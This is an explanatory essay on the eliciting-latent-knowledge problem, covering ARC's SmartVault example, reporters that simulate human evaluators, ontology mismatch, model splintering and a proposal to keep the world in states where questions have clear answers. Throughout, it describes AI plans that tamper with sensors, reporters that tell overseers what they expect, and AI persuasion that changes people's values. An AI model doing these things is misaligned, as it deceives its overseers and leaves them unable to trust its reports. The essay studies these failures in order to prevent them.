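# Keeping the world in states where human questions have clear answers

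## AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them

One proposed restriction would require powerful AI systems to keep the world in states where human questions have clear answers. Questions such as "is she alive?" or "is this the same person who left this morning?" nearly always have plain answers, because everyday life produces few cases where it is unclear how the words apply. A sufficiently capable AI could create many such cases, for instance by copying a mind or replacing a body one part at a time. Under the restriction, the AI would avoid creating them or would consult people first. Its overseers would then need answers only to questions they already know how to ask.

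The idea grew mainly out of work on the related problem of getting an AI to report what it has worked out about the world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act as people intend. They use "latent knowledge" to mean information that an AI uses to make its predictions but that the predictions do not reveal. When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

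### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can work together to stop very sophisticated robberies, but the owner does not know how to operate them all, so an AI controls them. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People cannot follow most of the action sequences, but they can watch the forecast footage and judge whether it looks good. A second model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast footage the second model predicts people will approve.

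Some of the approved sequences protect the diamond. Others end with a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with the camera showing a picture of a diamond while a robber carries off the real one. The footage looks the same in all these cases, and the search selects plans by their footage. The search can therefore select a bad plan without any aim of deceiving people, because faking a picture may be easier than stopping a thief.

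More cameras and more attentive viewers would help, perhaps for a long time. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on them. A capable enough system might find plans that defeat every sensor at once, and it seems precarious to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. Refusing to run plans that nobody understands would remove the danger, but somebody may run them anyway if they work very well.

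### Translating and simulating

To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must account for whatever produces that image, such as a fake stone or a doctored video feed. In that loose sense it "knows" about the theft. The proposal is to train a reporter, an additional output stage that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People could then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without needing to understand how the robbery worked.

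Training a reporter requires examples with correct answers, and people can supply those answers only for situations they understand. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI run the vault first. Any tampering it attempts is crude enough for people to spot, so they can label each case with confidence. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy cases will still do so when a stronger AI runs the vault.

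Christiano and colleagues test that hope on a simplified predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, called nodes. Arrows show which nodes depend on which, and each node has a probability distribution given the nodes that feed into it. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the footage and for the actions, infers probabilities for everything else, and reads off the second part of the footage. In this simplified picture, people also have a Bayes net, with nodes for things like the location of the diamond. The training could produce two quite different reporters.

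The direct translator computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. Its answer is some function *f*(*z*), where *z* is everything the predictor has inferred. If the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, the translator can search those points for the diamond and set the human node to "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack" accordingly. The human simulator uses only the footage *v* and the actions *a*, and its answer is whatever a person would believe on seeing them.

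The training set contains only cases where a person can tell from *v* and *a* what happened, and in those cases the two answers agree. Both reporters therefore get the same score, and the data give no reason to expect one over the other. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an earlier entry on Arbital, a website that covered AI alignment, traces the problem to how labels are produced. A strawberry travels from a farm to a pedestal, where one person places it and another sees it and classifies it, producing the label. A system that learns from the label may learn about the strawberry or about the classifier's judgement.

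Richer data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. One person could operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching, and the case could then be labeled using what the operator knows. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right, but it is still simulating a human. It fails later, when a stronger AI exploits some property of transistors that no human understands.

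Another option is to favour whichever reporter is simpler. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But that dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes more complicated, with no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to the penalties they examined, though they left some versions open for further work. By their strict standard, a method fails if it fails in any coherent scenario, however unlikely. They thought it plausible that a mixture of these methods would work in practice on the more straightforward cases. The argument shows that training on easy cases does not guarantee an honest reporter, but it gives little indication of how often training would produce a dishonest one.

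Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a version of the point. They represent the training set-up as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose nodes include the AI's decisions and the score it receives. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of a variable *Y*. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI's own model rates most probable. That is, *y* is the honest answer when

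Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every alternative *y*′,

where the probabilities come from the AI's model and *o* is what the AI observes. For a capable enough AI with enough information, honest and truthful answers coincide, which makes it tempting to train for honesty by rewarding truth. But an evaluator can reward only what it takes to be true. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, then every AI that performs optimally across the board ends up simulating the evaluator.

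Their main theorem covers the more favourable case where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose engineers train an AI to judge whether computer code is correct, and every label they give it is right. The AI may have learned to predict whether code is correct, or whether an engineer would call it correct. Only code with bugs too subtle for an engineer to notice would reveal the difference. Training may produce the second kind of AI, the simulator, if the evaluator would err anywhere outside the training conditions and the training method does not favour some equally capable AIs over others. Methods that rely on behaviour alone therefore cannot guarantee an honest reporter. The theorem does not rule out methods that have a built-in bias towards honest reporters, or methods that examine the network's internal workings.

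### When the concepts do not line up

In the example of the points in space, the translation is easy to write down. It would be much harder to find if the predictor's basic concepts had no simple relation to human ones. Philosophers and AI researchers call the basic concepts in which a person or an AI represents the world an ontology, and an ontology mismatch occurs when the AI's ontology does not match that of its overseers. Christiano and colleagues arrived at the issue by asking whether people could adopt the best predictive model that machine learning can find. They might be able to, but that model might have no node for "diamond" or "robber", and then the people using it could no longer say whether the diamond was safe.

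The standard examples of a mismatch between human and AI concepts come from physics. People think of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI represents only atoms and empty space, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses a theory of vibrating strings. The AI's concepts can also be higher-level than people's. An AI might forecast events decades ahead from alien principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. It would still predict well what individuals say, so a reporter attached to it could easily end up simulating their answers.

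Christiano and colleagues do not think a deep mismatch in physics is likely, and they expect one would be comparatively easy to handle, because people could study how the new structures give rise to the familiar ones. They worry most about what they call messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal workings are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and may not be anything a person would call a concept. For example, the AI might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world, or work directly with a mass of correlations that has no layers. They point out that parts of large language models make sense to researchers and much else does not, but they concede that the models may turn out to think mostly in familiar terms.

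*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) makes a related case by describing human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, each containing concepts the other lacks. The paper predicts that even the concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on careful inspection.

How much harm a mismatch does depends on what sort of translation exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses a favourable case, in which a linear map turns the AI's internal features into features that people recognise. The ambiguity in people's feedback then disappears if they can use the map to read the AI's internal state, or if the situations they already understand are varied enough. This is much more hopeful than ARC's worst case, but it depends on the linear map, which might not exist when the mismatch is messy.

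### Hidden facts and unsettled questions

All of this assumes that there is a right answer for the reporter to give. If an AI represents the vault as a cloud of atoms, translating that into human terms is hard, but the diamond is still either in the vault or not. In a December 2021 comment on the ARC work, the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar pointed out that there may not always be a right answer, and separated two problems. In the first, the observations mislead people about a state of the world that they would understand if they could see it. In the second, seeing everything would not help, because the state itself does not determine the answer.

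If a robber swaps a diamond in a vault for a fake and runs off with the original, people may have no idea how the robber got past the sensors. But once they learn about the swap, they can easily answer no to the question "is the diamond in the room?" The question is harder if somebody instead replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. No stone ever leaves the pedestal, but eventually none of the original matter is left. Even a person with a complete record of every atom's movements could be unsure whether the diamond had been stolen, and no further fact about the vault would settle it.

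Christiano and colleagues use this pair to mark the limits of their project. They count a failure only if the AI understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew it was wrong. The quick swap is a central example of an undetectable robbery and can meet that test. The atom-by-atom replacement is a non-central example, and they set such cases aside, an approach they call narrow elicitation. Friedl and colleagues also set them aside, by assuming in their proofs that the AI and its developers share one set of variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. They acknowledge that without those assumptions it is hard even to say what an honest answer would be.

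Christiano accepted Kumar's distinction and said the ARC work concerned misleading observations. He had a reservation about dividing whole states of the world into those people understand and those they do not, because some properties of the world can be clear in a given state while others are unclear. In a building with one ordinary room and one bizarre room, questions about the ordinary room still have clear answers, although real cases would seldom divide so neatly. Similarly, in the vault where the diamond is slowly replaced, the question of whether the door is locked still has a clear answer.

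Kumar's comment ended with a warning that applies to both problems. An AI that optimises for human approval may seek out confusing worlds that look good, because undeserved approval is easiest to win there. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* contains an earlier form of the argument. It imagines a malicious superintelligence that designs a future to pass every check people can think of, while including as much harm as the checks allow. It then argues that no malicious designer is needed, because if such worlds are possible, a powerful enough search for worlds that pass the checks could find one anyway. A direct translator would be a strong defence against the fake diamond, because it would report the fake. It would be a weaker defence against the diamond being replaced atom by atom, because it would have no clear answer to give about whether the diamond is still there,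 and the footage would look as good as ever.

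## When a human question has a determinate answer

An AI can avoid unclear cases only if there is some way to say which cases are unclear. Christiano and colleagues give most of a definition in explaining narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to people. Based on their explanation, a question is determinate in a given state of the world if its right answer would be clear to a person who understood what was happening there.

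This imagined person knows more about the situation than any real overseer does, but uses words as people use them now. If she could also invent new meanings, she could make almost any question determinate by choosing what its words mean. The answer can be unwelcome. "Is she alive?" is determinate if the woman plainly died a week ago. Keeping questions determinate therefore preserves the possibility of asking whether people are safe, but doesn't by itself keep them safe.

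### From one question to a range of states

Let *D*(*q*) be the set of states in which the question *q* is determinate. For a list *L* of questions, the determinate range is the set of states in which all of them are determinate:

Det(*L*) = the intersection of *D*(*q*) over every *q* in *L*.

Adding to the list cannot enlarge the range. If *L*′ contains everything in *L* and more, a state has to pass all the old tests and some new ones, so Det(*L*′) is a subset of Det(*L*).

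The range of permitted states therefore depends on which questions are on the list. An empty list admits every state. A list of every question people can ask would exclude even the present world, where many men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Christiano and colleagues mention whether people are alive, healthy and happy. Even "healthy" has borderline cases today, such as a person with slightly raised blood pressure, so a workable list would have to drop some questions or accept rougher answers to them. But dropping questions admits more states. If the list covered survival but not identity, an AI could blend people's memories until nobody could say who was who, and the list would still admit the result as long as everyone was clearly alive.

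The definition starts from single questions because Christiano has reservations about sorting whole states into clear and unclear ones. In his example of a building with an ordinary room and a bizarre one, "is Alice alive?" has a clear answer if Alice is in the ordinary room. "How many people are in the building?" may not have one if the bizarre room holds something between one person and two. The wording of the question also matters. If somebody has died in the ordinary room, the answer to "is everyone in the building alive?" is clearly no, whatever the bizarre room contains.

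Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a similar point about preferences in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. In a world with a species of willing slaves, the features we usually associate with the word "slave" no longer all occur together, so it is hard to say what opposing slavery would require. People in that world would still be quite sure they did not want to be slaves themselves.

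Taking the intersection loses some of this detail, because one unclear answer excludes a whole state. An AI could instead track each question separately, so that strange events in one room would not count as the loss of everything in the building.

### Ignorance, mechanisms and values

Many questions have determinate answers that are hard to find. The simplest reason is missing information, as in the quick diamond swap. Philosophers have found it easy to confuse missing facts with unsettled meanings. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann argued that most empirical concepts have "open texture", meaning they are "not delimited in all possible directions". As *Open Texture and Analyticity* explains the idea, when a new kind of case turns up, nothing has yet determined whether the word applies to it. Waismann's examples, which Zeifert recalls in *Rethinking Hart*, include a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears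 and radioactive gold. People define gold by contrast with a few other metals, and that definition does not settle every possible case.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* faults Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. The disappearing friend could illustrate either. If the friend has slipped through a trapdoor, the onlookers only lack a fact. If they have all the facts and still can't say whether the person who comes back is their friend, the question is indeterminate. If Waismann is right that no empirical concept covers every possible case, then every question about the world is indeterminate in some possible state. Drafting the list more carefully won't change that, so the remaining option is to control which states come about.

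People can also know what to call an event without understanding how it happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in the brain of a man named Bob. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", because the machines altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. People accept "randomness" as a full explanation of a random choice, so the machines are one more detail of brain chemistry that nobody understands. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People would explain this answer by saying that he learned it and remembers it. They don't know how memory works at the level of neurons, but their explanation still refers to something real in Bob's head. If somebody has hollowed out that part of his brain and a machine now produces the word, that explanation is clearly false.

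People can disagree about values even when the descriptive questions have determinate answers. Two relatives can agree on every fact about a patient, including that he is alive, and still disagree about whether the doctors should continue treatment. There may be no answer that both would accept, even in the most ordinary hospital, which is a reason to build the list out of descriptive questions. Description and value can't always be separated, because calling a life "happy" both describes it and recommends it.

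### The chair

Christiano and colleagues discuss borderline cases, including a version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks people replace one by one. An AI describes the world as fundamental fields in constant flux, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects that persist. An overseer asks, "is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The AI's description contains no lasting object, but the AI should still answer yes. For the overseer, the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

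If somebody removed the chair at 7:05 and put a lookalike in its place, the answer is no. If somebody replaced it one tiny piece at a time during that minute, it is unclear whether it still counts as the same chair. But it looks the same because somebody chose matching parts, so it is plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because it sat there undisturbed.

| Between 7:05 and 7:06 | Is there a chair here? | Is it the same chair? | Does it look the same because nothing happened to it? |
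|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody swapped it for a lookalike | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody replaced it piece by piece | Yes | Unclear | No |

A list containing only "is there a chair here?" allows all three histories. Adding "is it the same chair?" excludes the piecemeal replacement. Replacing that second question with the one about why the chair looks the same allows all three histories again, and people can still find out about both kinds of interference.

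The question about causes tends to stay determinate because it depends less on how precise human concepts are. To say whether a rebuilt chair is the same chair, people would need a rule for how much replacement a chair can survive, and they have never had to agree on one in everyday life. The ordinary explanation of the chair's appearance is a specific claim about the past minute, and rebuilding the chair makes that claim false under any rule.

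Christiano and colleagues apply the same approach to people. When humans look safe in a predicted future, they most want to know why. In the ordinary history, people went on living normally, and functioning cameras recorded them. In other histories, the camera is pointed at a moving picture, the figures are automata, or actors have learned to appear happy. Those scenes look normal only because somebody has worked to make them so, since a moving picture could show almost anything. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary history from all the others, but it doesn't have to explain the others. If the true story involves technology that nobody understands, "it just happened by chance" would be a good enough answer, because people would then know that the ordinary story is false.

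Questions about causes also have borderline cases. A chair that has been "sitting there the whole time" has also gathered dust, and its owner may have tightened a screw. Somewhere between tightening a screw and replacing every part, it becomes unclear whether something relevant happened to the chair. An unusual cause is also not necessarily a bad one. A patient with an artificial hip walks normally because a surgeon intervened, and nobody is alarmed by this. People who get the answer "not for the usual reason" know where to look, but they still have to decide whether they mind.

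### The strawberry and the miasma

Suppose people ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Christiano and colleagues would expect a useful answer about where the strawberry came from. Somebody who wants one from a plant can ask whether this one was picked from a plant, and the answer is no. They would not expect a useful answer to "is that really a strawberry?", because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry.

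The AI might respond by assembling an object with the right DNA and picking the fruit from that, which would leave it unclear whether the object was a strawberry plant. Ordinary strawberry plants grow from the seeds of other strawberry plants, so a person can ask whether this one did, then ask the same about its parent, and so on. Eventually the chain either reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange and is undoubtedly a strawberry plant, or ends where the AI intervened. Nobody has to define a strawberry in terms of atoms. But the method rejects any strawberry with an unusual ancestry, including one that people would have been happy to eat.

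Sometimes the human concept is itself mistaken. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such clusters, Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say that miasma was present. Something real causes the clusters that people have learned to recognise, and "miasma" is their word for it. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say that there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness looks the same.

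They add that they would never count a case about miasma as a clear failure of a method, because the concept is too thin to support unambiguous statements. The concept is also a problem for the definition of determinacy. A person who understood what had happened at the party would know about viruses, and might refuse to say either that there was miasma or that there wasn't. A question that rests on a false theory may no longer have an answer for someone with the understanding that the definition requires. The question "did these people fall ill for the reason that guests at parties usually fall ill together?" avoids the problem, because people with either theory can use it, and it still distinguishes an outbreak of flu from a poisoning.

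### Model splintering

All these cases involve features that normally occur together. A chair that looks the same is normally made of the same wood, and something that tastes like a strawberry normally grew on a plant. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when such features stop occurring together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, holds that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. A label stops applying well when the correlation fails, as the old definition of death did once surgeons could restart a stopped heart.

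Armstrong gives a formal version in *Technical model refinement formalism*. A model has three parts: a set *F* of features, such as the temperature of a room; a set *E* of environments that the model covers; and a probability distribution *P*, which describes how the features are related. A refinement is a second model that covers everything the old one did, possibly in more detail or with new environments added, and predicts at least as well. A map *h* takes environments in the new model to their counterparts in the old one, though some may have none.

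Now take a function *R* on the old environments. It could be a reward, or it could equal 1 where the word "alive" applies and 0 where it doesn't. A refactoring of *R* is a function *R*\* on the new environments such that

*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*h*(*e*)) wherever *h*(*e*) exists.

*R*\* must agree with *R* in familiar situations but can differ from it in any way elsewhere. A refactoring is natural if it is also simple or intuitive. The refinement splinters *R* if there is no unique natural refactoring, which usually means the old concept has several reasonable successors.

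*Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of an AI that talks to a series of people, each of whom then clicks a button to say whether they are happy or disappointed with it. The AI's reward is 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one. Later the AI starts to notice smiles, and finds that in its old data people smiled almost exactly when they clicked "happy". Whether the reward depends on clicks or on smiles makes no practical difference while the two go together. Then some people smile and leave without clicking, and some bored people click at random. The reward has now splintered, because a reward for clicks and a reward for smiles both fit the old data but favour different behaviour.

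Armstrong also proposes a way to measure the damage. Give each candidate reward *r* a weight *f*(*r*), which is higher for rewards that are simple and fit the data well. Let *m*(*r*) be the most that the AI could expect to score if it pursued *r* alone. The measure is

Σ *f*(*r*)·*m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*)·*r*),

the gap between pursuing each candidate separately and pursuing their weighted mixture. Suppose clicks and smiles each have weight ½. One policy scores 1 on clicks and 0 on smiles, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.6 on both. Pursuing each separately gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, while the best policy for the mixture scores 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. If a single policy scored 1 on both, the gap would be zero. The measure depends on the list of candidates, and it cannot register a conflict with a reward that the AI never considered.

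A question can keep its determinate answer in some states even after the concept it uses has splintered. It loses that answer only in states where the natural successors of the old concept disagree. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong says that a repainted car is trivially still a car, but that the old notion of temperature has at least two successors. One is the quantity that physicists define using energy and entropy, and the other is how hot or cold people feel. "Is it hot in here?" still has a clear answer in a sauna, because the two successors agree there.

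The choice between possible successors to a concept can affect much more than vocabulary. Armstrong considers whether people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, can be truly happy. His instinct is that they can. Either answer might be defensible in a dictionary, but an AI whose goal is to increase happiness may sacrifice these people's wellbeing to other ends if it decides that they cannot be truly happy.

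People disagree about how often concepts splinter in ordinary life. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any capable AI will normally face such shifts in a world that it is itself changing. For example, once millions of people write with AI, the difference between human and machine authorship becomes an ethical question that nobody had in mind when developers fixed the system's values. The paper also cites words like "fairness", "transparency" and "safety", which were contested long before AI. These examples are good evidence that a long list of questions would soon include some without clear answers, but weaker evidence about a short list built around questions like "is she alive?", which AI-assisted writing doesn't make harder to answer.

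### Does sameness depend on the observer?

In the discussion of ARC's report, Charlie Steiner objected that whether a diamond is still the same diamond depends on how people model diamonds, not just on the diamond itself. If he is right, an AI could know the position of every atom in the vault and still need a theory of human concepts to answer the question, and there may be more than one reasonable theory.

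Armstrong's experience with image classifiers gives the objection some support. In the AXRP interview, he describes training images that show either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. A machine could just as well sort the images by the upper left curve of a zero, or by any of hundreds of other fragments. Which features are worth distinguishing depends on which ones vary separately in later images, and the original labels don't settle that. The formal definition of splintering doesn't settle it either, because someone has to judge which refactorings are natural.

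Christiano replied that people can recognise clear failures without a precise definition. Christiano and colleagues likewise leave the word "knows" undefined, and instead list signs that, taken together, would make it hard to deny that an AI knew a better answer than the one it gave. The first three signs are that the question is plainly about something in the real world, that people roughly understand that thing's observable effects, and that the two answers are very different. The other two are that the AI understands how people use the relevant words, and that some feature of its computation tracks the truth and improves its performance for that reason. Every method they examined failed in cases where all these signs were obvious, so the exact boundary of "knows" made no difference.

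That defence works well for a research method, because researchers looking for counterexamples can choose the clearest ones. It works less well for a restriction on what an AI may do. An AI that has to stay inside the determinate range will meet cases near the edge even if nobody chooses them, so it would need either a sharper boundary or a wide margin.

Some concepts may depend on the observer less than Steiner's objection suggests. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They derive the conditions under which the first agent can be certain that her variable is a function of the other's, whatever variable he uses to explain the link between the observations. Her variable must account for everything the two observations have in common, so that they are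 independent once its value is known, and she must be able to work out that value from either observation alone. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. It can be worked out from either region, and once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do.

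If a concept passes this test, the other agent's model must already contain it in some form, so questions about it do not depend on one person's way of dividing up the world. But many sets of observations have no variable that passes. Sameness over time can also fail the test. If the two observations are the chair at 7:05 and the chair at 7:06, each reveals the chair's shape and colour, but neither alone reveals whether somebody rebuilt it in between. A good replacement preserves exactly the properties that both observations share. The rebuilding might pass with a different pair of observations, such as the discarded parts and the carpenter's memory of the job, since either could reveal it. This gives some support to ARC's preference for asking what happened to the chair rather than whether it is the same one.

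## The argument that safety never depends on borderline questions

Some questions stay unclear however carefully people phrase them, but Christiano and colleagues think people can probably manage without the answers. They limit their project to narrow elicitation, so the AI doesn't have to answer such questions, explain new concepts or report events that people have no way of asking about.

The reason for this limit is partly practical. They would start with narrow elicitation even if they later had to solve a harder problem, and they suggest that most readers focus on this motivation. But they also think there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They support this with an intuitive argument and sketches of how the details might work, but don't claim to have proved it.

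### The argument in five steps

Christiano and colleagues compare a good future to the diamond in the SmartVault. An AI can guard a diamond without knowing what its owner will eventually do with it. Perhaps an AI could also guard people without knowing what they will eventually decide to value. The reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. If things go well in the near term, people are recognisably alive, healthy and free.
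2. In futures like that, the questions that matter have determinate answers.
3. So if it is unclear whether people are alive or well, something has already gone wrong.
4. An AI can therefore reject unclear futures without working out the right answers in them.
5. Harder questions, such as what people should ultimately want, can wait until people are wiser.

Suppose an AI predicts that one of its plans would end with two people's memories mixed together. On this argument, it can choose another plan, so it doesn't have to decide which person is which.

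The inference to step 3 is valid, but it runs in only one direction. Write *G* for "this future is going well", *D* for "the important questions have determinate answers" and *A* for "those answers are acceptable". The first two steps give

*G* ⇒ *D* and *A*,

from which it follows that a future without *D* is also without *G*. People who approve a plan because they got clear and reassuring answers are relying on the converse:

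*D* and *A* ⇒ *G*.

The five steps do not establish that, so the argument can fail in two ways. A good future might contain unclear cases, and the AI would then reject something people wanted. A bad future might also be one where every question has a clear and reassuring answer, and people would approve it.

The argument also depends heavily on how long the near term lasts. Christiano and colleagues have people judge roughly the next 24 hours, when they can tell whether they have eaten and whether anyone has shot them. Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can quite easily keep people safe and fairly happy, even while it carries out complicated plans for them. It is hard to imagine a day going well in a way that nobody would recognise, but easy to imagine such a century, because people's descendants might flourish in ways that would look like illness or captivity today.

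### Unclear futures that people choose

Suppose a woman has a disease that slowly destroys her neurons. Each time a cluster of cells fails, surgeons replace it with an electronic device that does the same job. She agrees to every operation and keeps working and seeing her friends. After twenty years, none of her original brain tissue is left. A neurologist with complete records might be unsure whether the patient who woke from the last operation was the same person who had the first. Although the disease harmed her, this unclear question came from the treatment, which she wanted and which seems to have helped her.

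A voluntary upload is a sharper case. A dying man asks technicians to scan his brain and simulate it on a computer, although the scan will destroy the brain. He has thought about this for years, and he would rather have it be unclear whether he survives than certainly die. Afterwards the simulation talks as he did and thanks the technicians. The question "Is he alive?" now has no clear answer, whereas without the scan the answer would soon have been a clear no.

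These cases refute the claim that ambiguity always means something has gone wrong, but ambiguity could still be evidence of trouble. Suppose unclear cases turn up in 1 of every 1,000 futures that go well and in 1 of every 10 that go badly. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the future is bad by 100. That would be a good reason to reject a plan, even though rejecting plans on this basis would occasionally rule out a good one. But the strength of the evidence depends on how people live. If neural prostheses became routine, and unclear cases turned up in 1 of every 10 good futures as well, finding one would not change those odds.

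Another concession is to apply the claim only to unclear states that nobody chose. An AI that gradually replaced people's brains on its own initiative would still have done something plainly wrong. In the case of the dying man, people can ask before the scan whether he requested it and whether he understood that nobody could promise he would survive it, and both questions have determinate answers. This version fits both examples better, but it relies heavily on consent, so an AI that could change what people want could get around it.

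A defender of the argument could instead accept the loss. Humanity might reasonably put off uploading for fifty years until it understood the matter better, and fifty years is a short delay on the scale that Christiano and colleagues have in mind. But the delay would be a much greater loss for someone who will be dead within a month.

### Rejecting a future without interpreting it

Noticing that a question has no clear answer is often easier than deciding what the answer should be. If somebody grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust on the pedestal, "is the diamond in the vault?" no longer has a clear answer. An AI needs only to notice this to reject a plan that leads to it. Answering the question well might also require working out what the owner really wanted to know, perhaps whether she can still sell the stone.

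Current methods may be poor even at that. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the elicitation methods they tested were often overconfident on normative questions.

The AI also needs an acceptable alternative when it rejects a plan because the outcome is unclear. Suppose an AI directs an ambulance crew to a cyclist with a severe brain injury. He will die within minutes unless the crew restarts his heart, but if they do, he will probably end up in a condition in which doctors disagree about whether he is alive. An AI that rejected every plan with an unclear outcome would leave him to die, and most people would want the crew to try to save him.

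The rule could rank unclear futures above clearly bad ones, but then the AI would be doing some of the interpretation that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. It would be assuming that possible survival is better than clear death, and people might not always agree. Having one's mind half merged with a stranger's, for example, might be worse than dying. The rule therefore works best in situations like the SmartVault, where the AI chooses among many plans and the owner can safely reject all the strange ones.

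### Harm that leaves every answer clear

Christiano and colleagues themselves describe futures that are bad even though the questions people would think to ask have clear and reassuring answers. In their main example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make as many paperclips as possible shows someone a ten-second advertisement. It has no obvious effect at first, but five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes much of her time to making them. Throughout, she is alive, healthy, happy and plainly the same person. An AI that judges outcomes by what she concludes after careful thought will count a world full of paperclips as a great success and help bring it about.

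Christiano and colleagues also mention a virus that completely changes a person's long-term values but has few effects that anyone would soon notice. The machines in Bob's brain could do something similar. When they made him say "7", they settled a choice that people already regarded as random. Someone who controlled them could steer his life by influencing thousands of similar choices, such as which book he picks up or which friend he calls, without ever producing an event that needed an explanation. The machines might also sit in his neurons for years and do almost nothing, and Christiano and colleagues don't ask the AI to report even that.

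Asking whether the ordinary explanation of an event is true doesn't expose such interference, because many ordinary explanations include chance, and the reporter cannot distinguish real chance from a clever plan that works for reasons nobody understands. If people are safe for reasons they don't understand, the reporter can confirm that they are safe, but it cannot tell them whether the same unknown causes are also changing what they will want in ten years.

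People could ask whether somebody chose the advertisement in order to change what they value. They already understand that question, and in the marketer's case the answer is yes. But somebody chose nearly every advertisement in order to influence the people who see it. And if the advertisement came out of an automated search through thousands of plans, there may be no intention for the reporter to find. People really want to know whether anything they wouldn't approve of is influencing their decisions. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they studied could answer that, so they looked for an approach that doesn't require the answer.

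### Comparing possible histories

The remedy relies on manipulation being rare. Hardly any possible advertisements would make a viewer favour paperclips, and she sees one of these only because somebody carefully selected it.

Before she watches anything, the viewer has no strong preference among a great many possible advertisements. The AI predicts what she would think five years later if she watched each one. In almost all cases, she thinks that a world devoted to paperclips would be pretty bad. Only the version of her who saw the marketer's advertisement disagrees. The AI can therefore discount that version's opinion without knowing how the advertisement worked, or even that it manipulated her.

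In a simplified form, number the histories from 1 to *n*, and let *V*ᵢ(*o*) be the rating that her future self in history *i* gives to an outcome *o*. The AI doesn't use the rating from the history that actually happens. It uses the average,

(1/*n*) Σ *V*ᵢ(*o*).

Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. The version of her who saw the marketer's advertisement rates the paperclip world 1, and the other 999 versions rate it 0. If she actually sees the marketer's advertisement, her own rating is 1, but the average across all 1,000 versions is 0.001.

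A related idea is meant to stop the AI itself from manipulating people. Suppose people ask an AI to build up resources for them to use later, and its score depends on how pleased they are with the result. In a competitive economy, persuading them to be delighted with very little may be easier than making money, which would make persuasion the better plan. Christiano and colleagues would separate the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. People in another possible future would see that this one lacks the resources, so making its inhabitants easy to please would not improve the score.

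Christiano and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this proposal. The comparison requires the AI to predict what would have happened if it, or someone else, had acted differently. This is fairly easy when the AI chooses by listing its own options and forecasting the results of each, but much harder when it has to reason about the options open to a rival or a future copy of itself. They think it quite plausible that this would remain an open problem even if narrow elicitation worked perfectly.

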